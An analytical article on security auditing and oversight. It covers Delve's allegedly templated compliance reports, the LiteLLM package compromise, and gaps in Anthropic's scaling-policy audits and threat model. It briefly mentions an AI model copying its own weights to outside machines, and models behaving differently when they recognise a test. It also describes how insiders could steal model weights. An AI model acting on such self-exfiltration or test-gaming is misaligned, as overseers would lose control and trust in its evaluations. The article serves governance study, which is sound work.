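DeepDelver distinguishes an auditor that signs off on tests it knows it never ran from an honest one deceived by false board minutes. It believes that Delve misled Prescient Assurance, the auditor of Lovable, a start-up whose users build software with AI. Prescient wrote tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, but the system description and list of controls came from Delve's template, and Lovable allegedly used the same invented board minutes as other customers. The description also mentioned remote-access protections that were not on the list of controls, so Prescient did not test them. If Delve did mislead Prescient, replacing a careless audit firm with a good one would solve only part of the problem.

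### The attack on LiteLLM

A few days after the allegations appeared, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Delve customer. LiteLLM is a widely used AI gateway, a program that connects a company's software to many AI models. It had obtained two security certifications through Delve, DigitalToday reported. On March 24, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's open-source package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. These versions contained malware that steals credentials such as passwords and access keys.

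TechInformed reported that the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, while TierZero puts it at about three hours. LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials, paused new releases and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The attack also harmed other companies, including Mercor, an AI staffing firm that faced at least four class-action lawsuits over stolen personal information, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. ComplianceHub noted that one of the first lawsuits, filed on April 1, named only Mercor as a defendant, not LiteLLM or Delve.

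On March 30, LiteLLM announced that it would leave Delve and seek new certifications through a rival, Vanta. Its chief technology officer said the company would choose its own independent auditor. Dholakia's announcement on LiteLLM's website, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, does not mention Delve or give a reason for the change.

The timing does not establish that a false audit let the attackers into LiteLLM. The leaked drafts do not show which of LiteLLM's controls were missing, and a proper examination might also have missed the weakness. On March 19, attackers used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner that many software teams run. If they reached LiteLLM through Trivy, as the sequence suggests, they exploited a compromise that was five days old. A Type 2 auditor tests a past period, and an annual supplier review carried out in January, like ANS Group's,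 would not reveal a scanner compromised in March.

The audit's scope may not have included the altered software either. The attackers changed a free package that people install on their own machines, whereas a SOC 2 report may cover only the service that a company hosts for its customers.

A good auditor could still have lowered the risk. If the examination covered software releases, the auditor could have asked which programs could read the credentials for publishing on PyPI. If one of them was a scanner that updated itself, LiteLLM could have isolated it or pinned it to a fixed version. But the SOC 2 criteria don't guarantee that an auditor will ask this question. To learn whether proper audits prevent such attacks, researchers would have to compare breach rates among many similar companies with and without proper audits.

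### Who checks the auditors

In the United States, only an accounting firm licensed by a state board of accountancy may sign a SOC 2 opinion, and the board can withdraw the licence. These firms also undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which another accounting firm examines their quality controls and engagement files. A reviewer who found an opinion with no record of testing would recognise the problem at once. But the reviewer reads only some of the files, and a busy firm can sign hundreds of opinions between reviews. The firm under review also chooses and pays the reviewer.

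ISO 27001 certificates have a separate system of oversight. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, assess certification firms by examining their files and watching their auditors work. Accreditation is voluntary, so a firm without it can still issue certificates. Inc. reported the allegation that Delve used unaccredited overseas firms, but Delve says the firms in its network are accredited. Anyone who knows which firm issued a certificate can check the firm's accreditation in the accreditation bodies' directories.

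DeepDelver emphasises evidence that the audit firms operated from India behind American mailbox addresses. That matters if Delve told customers otherwise, but it is a poor guide to the quality of the work, since a licensed firm can supervise competent staff anywhere. The price is a better guide. When DeepDelver posed as a customer, a director of one firm offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 in total. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on the two combined.

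Neither licensing nor accreditation removes the commercial pressure on an auditor. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used two connected audit firms. An audit firm that depends on one platform for hundreds of clients risks losing all of them if it starts failing some. Delve replied that customers may choose any auditor, but a customer in a hurry has little reason to look for a stricter one.

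The customers' buyers could have provided another check, because they receive the reports and bear the risk. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies never opened the report and only recorded that it existed. Stricter buyers asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's employer lost several deals because it couldn't answer them honestly. Comparing two reports would have revealed the shared mistakes, but because the reports were confidential, most buyers saw only one supplier's report at a time. The audit firms and Delve were much better placed to notice the copying, and both earned money from each report.

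### What a reader can verify

Someone who has the full report can check a good deal without any access to the company. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from a security research firm, recommends checking the auditor's accreditation, how many clients it examines each year, and whether it has business ties to the compliance platform. The leaked files suggest further checks:

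- **The signature.** The firm on the cover should be the one that signed the opinion, and the state board's register should list its licence.
- **The description.** It should contain details that would be false of another company, such as the actual arrangement of its servers.
- **The scope of the tests.** The one leaked report with its own detailed description, from a company called Duos Edge, claimed all five SOC 2 categories. The auditor's tests covered only security.
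- **The events.** If the auditor recorded no changes among key staff in a year when the company announced a new head of security, somebody did not look.
- **The evidence.** A supplier that claims a penetration test should be able to show a summary of the results, with the tester's name and the dates.

An unflattering finding, like the one about ANS's staff handbook, can reassure readers that the auditor tested something, because no template would contain it. A report without deviations is not suspicious in itself, but it gives readers less evidence of testing.

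These checks can expose a careless fabrication, but they cannot prove that a well-written report is genuine. Only the working papers show whether the auditor opened the records, and readers do not normally receive them. A buyer with enough at stake can ask the auditor who designed the tests and when the auditor first saw the evidence. IANS suggests asking the platform a similar question: "What does your auditor access, and at what stage?"

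## Anthropic's ASL-3 audit clause and what followed

SOC 2 lets a developer exclude its main weight storage from the examination, but developers can set themselves stricter requirements. Anthropic did so in October 2024, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The new version included a clause on auditing the measures that protect model weights.

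### What the clause requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 consists of a Deployment Standard, which addresses misuse through the normal service, and a Security Standard, which addresses theft of the model's weights by attackers such as criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees, but not by states that specifically target the company.

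To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic needed a threat model, a set of protective measures, audits, and equivalent protection on partners' systems. The audit clause told the company to "develop plans" to audit and assess the design and implementation of its security programme, and to share the findings with management. Anthropic expected this work to include:

- independent validation of the threat model and the risk assessment
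- "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls"
- periodic, independent and broadly scoped tests by expert red-teamers who are "industry-renowned and have been recognized in competitive challenges"

These checks would complement each other well, but the clause commits Anthropic to much less. Anthropic can satisfy it with a plan, before anyone has audited anything. The word "independent" applies to the threat model review and the red-team tests but not to the sampling audit, so Anthropic's own staff could do that audit. The clause sets no deadline, sample size or tolerable rate of deviation, and it does not specify which contests count as qualifications for red-teamers. Management receives the findings "on an appropriate cadence", but Anthropic does not promise to publish them.

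Anthropic also decided internally whether the safeguards were good enough. Staff would make their case in a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether to approve it. Before going ahead, they would inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Both had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year. Anthropic said it would generally ask outside experts for feedback too, but mainly to improve its future methods.

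### Fixed promises or room to adapt

The original policy, published in September 2023, was more concrete about ASL-3 security. Anthropic said it would sweep its premises for intrusions, store sensitive weights centrally, and limit how many queries each set of credentials could make. The policy also called for a dedicated red team with ongoing access to designs and code. A fuller list of measures was due after RAND published its study on securing model weights. RAND did so in May 2024, but the list had not appeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy that October.

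Critics said the rewrite replaced specific promises with general themes. Outsiders could in principle check whether a company sweeps its offices, but almost any company can claim to have "strong perimeters". Defenders replied that the new version was more precise about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it should validate its defences. One critic came to accept the flexible approach because nobody yet knew which measures would work best, and a company bound to the wrong ones would waste resources, but added that a strong commitment of this kind requires external auditing.

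Anthropic's later choices support the case for flexibility. In 2025, the company described its limit on outbound data as the most unusual and experimental of its main new controls. The 2023 policy's summary of ASL-3 security had not mentioned such a limit, and a company working through a fixed list might have adopted it later or not at all. But if a company can choose its own controls, outsiders need another way to find out whether those controls are good. The audit clause was supposed to provide one, but Anthropic had left that clause flexible as well.

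Anthropic has since moved further in the same direction. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". Anthropic prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing model weights. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and suggests that regulators, auditors or standards bodies could judge the arguments.

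### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 protections, published with Claude Opus 4, includes a short section on audits. The table compares that section with the three expectations.

| Expectation in the 2024 policy | What Anthropic reported | What readers could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation of the threat model | It consulted outside partners to check that the threat model was complete | Who the partners were, and whether they found anything missing |
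| Sampling-based audit of operating effectiveness | Third parties audited the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and other auditors examined the company for SOC 2 Type 2, ISO and STAR | Whether anyone had sampled the new controls, over what period, and with how many deviations |
| Broad tests by renowned red-teamers | It used "world-class" penetration testers and red-teamers, who simulated attacks, and ran a bug bounty | Who they were, what they had permission to attack, and whether they reached the weights |

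The best evidence comes from the audits of the initial design, which Anthropic said produced "important suggestions" for improving the controls. The auditors therefore found faults worth correcting, and the company was willing to admit it. But Anthropic did not say which controls the auditors criticised or how serious the faults were. "Important suggestions" could describe advice to shorten how long an access permission lasts, or the discovery that one engineer could approve their own requests.

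These audits covered the design of the new controls, and Anthropic reported no sampling-based audit of how they worked in practice. This was partly because many of the controls were still new in May 2025. The SOC 2 Type 2 examination did test controls over a period of time, but its public scope leaves out training and research systems. Anthropic promised that third parties would continue to review its risk assessments, the design of its security measures and their effectiveness.

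A sample would have been especially useful because the company admitted that its controls had gaps. Its list of next steps began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large organisations have such exceptions, such as an old system that cannot use the new login method. Readers could not tell how many Anthropic had, or whether any could be used to reach the model weights.

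The two figures in the account do little to answer this question. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, but that count doesn't show how often each one worked. The share of employees in security and related roles was 5.2%, just inside the 5–10% that the policy had anticipated. In May 2024, Anthropic had put the share working in "security-adjacent areas" at around 8%. The company was growing fast and may have counted differently, so the lower share doesn't prove that the security team shrank.

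### Reasons to withhold the details

Some audit findings would help an attacker. An attacker could start with an uncorrected fault, and even a corrected one may reveal how the surrounding systems fit together. The names of individual testers could also help, since their laptops may hold notes on the company's weaknesses.

Anthropic said it described many of its security measures only in outline to save space and because security professionals already know such measures. In the same document, it named Deloitte and SecureBio among the organisations whose experts helped it understand biological and other weapons risks, and HackerOne as its partner in the jailbreak bounty. It did not name anyone who had audited or red-teamed its security.

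Anthropic could have published the name of the audit firm, the period covered, the number of requests sampled and the number of deviations without revealing any of its defences to a thief. ANS Group, the British hosting firm, published its samples along with the embarrassing result about its staff handbook. Anthropic has more determined enemies than ANS does, which justifies removing technical details from a finding, but not omitting that an auditor tested 60 requests and found two without approval.

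### A gap in the biological safeguards

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its classifiers, the AI systems that read messages to and from a model and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic runs these classifiers under the Deployment Standard to prevent misuse, not theft of the model's weights. The audit clause did not apply to them because it was part of the Security Standard, and the Deployment Standard had no equivalent.

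Anthropic pays people through outside vendors to converse with its models and rate the answers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms these people used. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

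The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which switched off the blocking and logging of flagged messages. Anthropic could then find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. The company had left vendors to vet contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

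The 2024 policy allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if other measures gave equivalent assurance. It suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring and log retention. Contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted, and whose flagged messages no reviewer saw, fit this exception poorly.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the testers' transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

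This is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous ones the model missed, staff would also have to read a random sample of those it did not flag, and the sample would have to be very large because misuse is so rare.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said it now thought similar undiscovered problems were more likely. The blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), called the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic did not hide the correction, though, and its willingness to correct a published assessment gives readers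 some reason to trust the next one.

### Why an ordinary sample would have missed it

An auditor who sampled only the traffic the classifiers screened would have found nothing wrong, because that traffic did not include the contractors' messages. A large random sample of all traffic to the models could have included some of them, but the auditor would still have needed to check whether the classifiers had run on each message, instead of only looking for harmful answers.

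A simpler test would have started from a list of every route people can use to reach a model: the public app, the API, cloud partners, internal tools and the contractors' platforms. A tester could then have used each route to send one message that should trigger the classifier. The classifiers were missing from all contractor traffic, so a single message on that route would have exposed the fault. An auditor could also have asked who was using the internal setting and found that 50,000 people outside the company were using it.

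Both tests would miss the contractors if nobody remembered to include them. Anthropic wrote that its first Risk Report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The gap was therefore in the threat model as well as in the classifiers' coverage, and an independent reviewer of the threat model might have been the most likely person to find it. A sample of approvals would also miss a route to the weights that everyone had forgotten.

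### The contractors with an API key

A second incident that Anthropic disclosed also involved contractors and was closer to a security breach. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few workers at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software access a model. They had used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Mythos Preview had no blocking biological classifiers on this route.

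The Next Web reported that the route was open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or breach the core networks.

A company can end a thief's access by cancelling a stolen key, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The fast response is good evidence that Anthropic can act on a warning. The weeks before it are evidence of weak detection, because the warning came from outside.

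### Reviews under version 3.4

By the time of these disclosures, Anthropic had changed its policy again. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, introduced the Risk Reports, which the company now publishes every three to six months. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company could always revise its earlier commitments, as the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, though some readers had thought of them as binding.

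Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, omits the audit clause. Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, and to report noteworthy changes and lapses in its Risk Reports. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

The policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In the first, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic states that this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm, for instance, that a Risk Report came out on time and that at least 200 employees received the full version, but would not establish whether an administrator had switched off two-party approval for a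 weekend.

External review of the Risk Report itself goes deeper, but Anthropic has to arrange it only if the report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

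Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether the first condition applies. It has less control over the second, because the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also declare a report significantly redacted, and the employees who see the full text can object. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review at any time. It did not request one for the August report, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, recommended that it request one at least for the next report.

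The terms of a full review are strong on paper. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions and publish their comments, including on whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic may not otherwise restrict what they publish.

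METR, the non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, carried out two reviews on quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in November, Anthropic also supplied extensive data from outside the report. It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

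### Who reviews the security

Neither of METR's reviews was about security, and the policy does little to ensure that a future review will be. Anthropic looks for reviewers with significant experience evaluating AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, especially those who understand how such evaluations can mislead, for example because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. These qualifications are sensible for judging whether a model could help to build a weapon, but they don't show that someone can audit access logs or break into a network.

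The policy allows a better arrangement. A Risk Report has to describe the company's security measures and discuss their effectiveness, and at least one external reviewer must see each section. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic divide the sections among reviewers by expertise, so it could give the security material to a specialist firm, though no rule requires it to.

A specialist would also need more than the report. The August edition's appendix on monitoring and blocking measures covers "Model weight security" in less than a page. A reviewer can judge from a paragraph about two-party approval whether the design sounds sensible, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. But to learn whether the control worked throughout the period, the reviewer would need the storage servers' records and the right to choose a sample from them. The policy doesn't guarantee either. The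 sampling-based audit that Anthropic envisaged in 2024 would have provided this access.

### The research threshold and the next Risk Report

The conditions for mandatory review became a practical question on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research. The threshold is met if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic said it based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

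One day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

It is unclear when Anthropic must seek external review. The policy applies that duty to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold, but the test Anthropic used measures the company's rate of progress, so no single model can cross the threshold. On a narrow reading, the company has met the threshold but still has no "highly capable" model. On a broader reading, the next Risk Report will need external review if it is significantly redacted. The broader reading better fits the rule's purpose, because outsiders most need to see behind the redactions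 when progress is accelerating.

An outside reviewer may also see the threshold differently from the company. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. If Anthropic had reached that view in August, the policy would have required an external review of any significantly redacted report.

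The determination does not oblige Anthropic to reach a particular level of security either. Under the 2024 policy, a model that crossed the research threshold required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, and the company expected to require protection against states as well. Version 3.4 recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models at this threshold, but the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Such logs could one day give an auditor the complete population that was missing in the contractor case.

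Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2. Risk Reports are scheduled every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

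## The dispute over who counts as an attacker at Anthropic

Anthropic said in May 2025 that outside partners had checked its threat model for completeness, but did not publish their findings. Six months later, a public dispute began over whether the threat model covered the people who run the data centres that hold Claude's weights.

### Validating a threat model

An auditor asks whether the controls work, while a validator asks whether the company has thought of the right attackers. A validator can work in five steps:

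1. List the assets and attackers before reading the company's own list. For model weights, this means finding every place that holds a copy and everyone who could reach it.
2. Compare the company's routes of attack with a catalogue that somebody else compiled, such as RAND's 38 ways to steal weights or MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques that real attackers have used.
3. Test what the company assumes about each attacker's money, skill and access. If it assumes that criminals cannot buy a newly discovered software flaw, the validator can look up what such flaws sell for.
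4. Trace each threat to a control that would stop or reveal it, and mark the threats that have none.
5. Record every attacker and route that the company left out, the reason, and who accepted the risk.

Reviewers who skip the first step because they already have the company's document will mostly check its answers and may never notice a question it leaves out. thezvi made a similar point about another threat model in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that of AI models working against their developers. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. thezvi objected that these arguments show little unless the eight were a "held out test set", meaning dangers that the company had not specifically prepared for.

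Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company activated ASL-3, covers parts of this method. It suggests ATT&CK as a way to connect threats, assets and routes, and requires a plan for revising the threat model. It does not require anyone to draw up a second list independently.

### The ASL-3 threat model

Version 2.2 divides possible thieves into two groups.

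| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | States that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from flaws unknown to the software's maker |
| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state, willingly or not |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Insiders who have such access or can request it |
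| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | |

In its account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also described six routes these attackers might take. The first four are ways to get in, the fifth is a way to reach more sensitive systems, and the sixth is the theft itself. The last column of the table lists questions a validator could ask.

| Route | Anthropic's examples | A control that addresses it | A validator's question |
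|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' devices | Malware, phishing, stolen laptops | Devices run only approved software | Do contractors' devices follow the same rule? |
| Suppliers | Altered software libraries, attacks on cloud providers | Extra reviews and signatures for code changes | What if the attacker works for the cloud provider? |
| Physical attacks | Office break-ins, hidden surveillance devices, coerced employees | Layered office security | Who can touch the machines in data centres? |
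| Cloud systems | Exposed servers, faulty settings | Separation of networks | Do all providers and regions use the same settings? |
| Widening of limited access | A user with few rights gains more | Two-party approval | Can a machine's operator avoid the approval system? |
| Removal of data | Transfers through networks, devices or outside services | Limits on outbound data | Could someone carry the data out of the building? |

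The physical examples include offices but not data centres, although partners' data centres hold the copies of Claude that serve many customers. Anthropic does require partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats, audit logs and approval of access for model deployments, but the published list does not mention physical access to the machines. One reason to let an outsider read the internal threat model is that it may be fuller than this summary.

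A validator starting afresh in 2026 might also count an AI model as a possible attacker. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discussed the possibility that a model could copy its own weights to outside machines and run there. That discussion is in a chapter on sabotage by AI, while the report's appendix on weight security lists only human attackers. An AI agent with standing access to a research cluster could have the same access as the insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out.

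### What changed in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, days before the company activated ASL-3. It left the lists of attackers in the main text unchanged but rewrote a footnote attached to the words "internal employees". The table compares the new footnote with the one in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which had been in force since March 31.

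| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Which insiders it excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |
| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Anyone with persistent access to systems that process model weights, or able to request temporary access |

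The new definition classifies insiders by their access rather than their skill. An engineer who can request access for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider even if unskilled, while a skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one. Anthropic kept two-party approval, which exists largely to restrain people who can request access, even though it no longer promised to stop dishonest employees in that group. RAND's SL3, by contrast, includes an insider with real access.

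Anthropic explained the change on the policy's last page. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. It said the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model did not significantly affect this risk. For models that automate AI research, it said the danger generally came from sabotage by the AI itself and did not depend on theft.

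The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, because a jailbreak needs no inside help and can spread quickly. Counting employees is less convincing, since one employee who publishes the weights gives them to everyone. The argument about AI research also leaves out the danger that a rival could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

Excluding insiders also weakens the promise to stop criminals. As a commenter on the later dispute pointed out, criminals often break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The controls that would stop them are often the same ones that would stop a dishonest employee. If many technical staff can request access to the weights, Anthropic cannot safely neglect the threat from insiders.

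Critics also suspected that Anthropic had narrowed its promise because it could not keep the old one. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Anthropic having reviewed its threat model before activation and found part of it unnecessary. Anthropic recorded the change openly and said in its ASL-3 announcement that it would keep improving "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". A validator could look for an internal assessment from before May 14 that compared the company's controls with the old wording.

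### The argument about cloud partners

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a similar text one or two months earlier.

Anthropic promised to protect Claude's weights against corporate espionage teams, with no stated exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three companies offer Claude through their cloud services in many regions, so Habryka inferred that the weights sit in many of their ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive ordered a theft, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine holding the weights, for example by altering the access logs or by redirecting a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

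The last step is the hardest for an outsider to check. Habryka relied partly on a paper in which Anthropic described the measures needed to protect a model from people with physical access to the hardware. Most of these measures were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers did not fully comply. His inference is fair, but a company can also publish such a paper after arranging better protection for itself.

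Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempted theft worth the risk in the following year. One critic put the chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers at about zero, because executives would face prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's executives had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. In any case, Anthropic's promise named types of attacker and was not limited to those with a strong motive.

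He also suspected that the new partnership with Microsoft had exposed the weights to a wider range of outside attackers, because he believed Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's and Google's. He offered no evidence and called himself "really not confident" about it. If true, this would be more serious than the main argument, because ordinary criminals are in scope under any interpretation.

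### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in the comments that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, with no exceptions for cloud partners, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later said by email that the May 14 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

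These are two different defences. Anthropic does not need the exclusion if the protections would stop a partner's executives, but if the exclusion covers those executives, Anthropic could meet its standard without being able to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, initially relied on the exclusion, saying that the attack was out of scope and that "insider" naturally includes people at other organisations who have authorised access. At the current level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists or small groups, and he doubted that theft by a cloud provider would add much to that risk. He promised to push for clearer wording or a revision in the next version of the policy.

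Habryka objected that under this reading perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders, when he and others had pictured 50 to 100. Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and he did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead.

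After this clarification, the remaining disagreement was mostly about hardware. A data-centre technician may be able to open a machine without having authorised access to the weights on it. Karnofsky said he considered such people in scope and had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but added that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

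Another commenter defended the hardware by pointing to Nitro, the system that runs Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon designed it for "zero operator access", meaning that even Amazon's most privileged staff have no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

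NCC Group's review is better evidence than either side's intuition because outsiders examined an actual system. But it covers only one provider, and a system designed so that staff cannot log in may still be vulnerable to someone who attaches equipment to the circuit board. The commenter cited Nitro as an example of what any competent provider does. That is a reason to expect similar protection at Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't show that they have it.

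### Testing both sides against the wording

The wording favours Habryka on who counts as an insider. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exclusion on the grounds that few employees could steal a model. Elsewhere, Anthropic's policy lists the insider risk programme under "Workforce" and vendors under "Supply chain". Under a separate requirement, Anthropic must document how its models will meet the same criteria in partners' environments.

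Karnofsky's first reading also has some support. The definition refers to an insider with access to certain systems, without specifying who employs that person. Security specialists often count contractors and vendors as insiders because a company has to trust them in similar ways to employees. Habryka was only about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

Anthropic might have done better to rely on the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Google and Microsoft employ researchers to find unknown software flaws, and three companies would fit on a list of ten. Habryka had already argued that the theft would not require such flaws, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly stop at ten. But the policy excludes groups based on their capabilities, whether or not a particular theft requires them. The policy doesn't name the ten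 groups, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had these companies in mind.

Even if Habryka is right about the wording, Anthropic broke its promise only if its protections would fail against a partner's espionage team. He had no inside knowledge of the machines, and Anthropic offered only its own assurance. This evidence is too weak to support the "probably" in his title, although he gave good reasons to check the protections.

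### A perfect audit and a stolen model

Suppose Habryka is right about the hardware, and an auditor examines Anthropic's controls for a year. The auditor finds that all 60 sampled requests for access to the weights had a second approver, the limit on outbound data worked every day, and every laptop ran only approved software. A red team attacks over the internet and fails to get in. Meanwhile, a technician in a partner's data centre, acting on a manager's orders, attaches equipment to a machine that is running the model for customers and copies the weights from its memory.

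The approval log has no entry for this theft because nobody requested access. The limit on outbound data did not slow the thief, who carried the weights out on a disk. An auditor who starts from the storage servers' record of reads can catch an engineer who bypassed the approval system, but the machine used in this theft had loaded the weights legitimately, so the auditor could correctly report no deviations.

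Testing a bigger sample, or even every request made that year, would not help the auditor. The red team could have found the route only with permission to work inside the partner's building, and a company is unlikely to pay to test an attack that its threat model omits. The validator's fourth step would expose the gap on paper, because anyone who tried to match "partner's technician with physical access" to a control would find that none of two-party approval, outbound limits and approved software would stop that person.

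### Facts and decisions about risk

An independent validator with access to Anthropic's contracts and its partners' staff could settle much of this dispute. The validator could establish:

- which data centres hold the weights, and whether the machines keep them encrypted while the model is running
- how many people at each partner have authorised access to the weights, and how many can touch the machines
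- whether Anthropic receives access logs that the partner's own managers cannot alter
- whether skilled attackers can extract dummy weights from one of the partner's standard machines, and how long they need

If the attackers succeeded in the last test, Anthropic would have to strengthen the machines or stop promising protection against partners' espionage teams. If they failed, that would support Karnofsky's impression, though another team with more time might still succeed.

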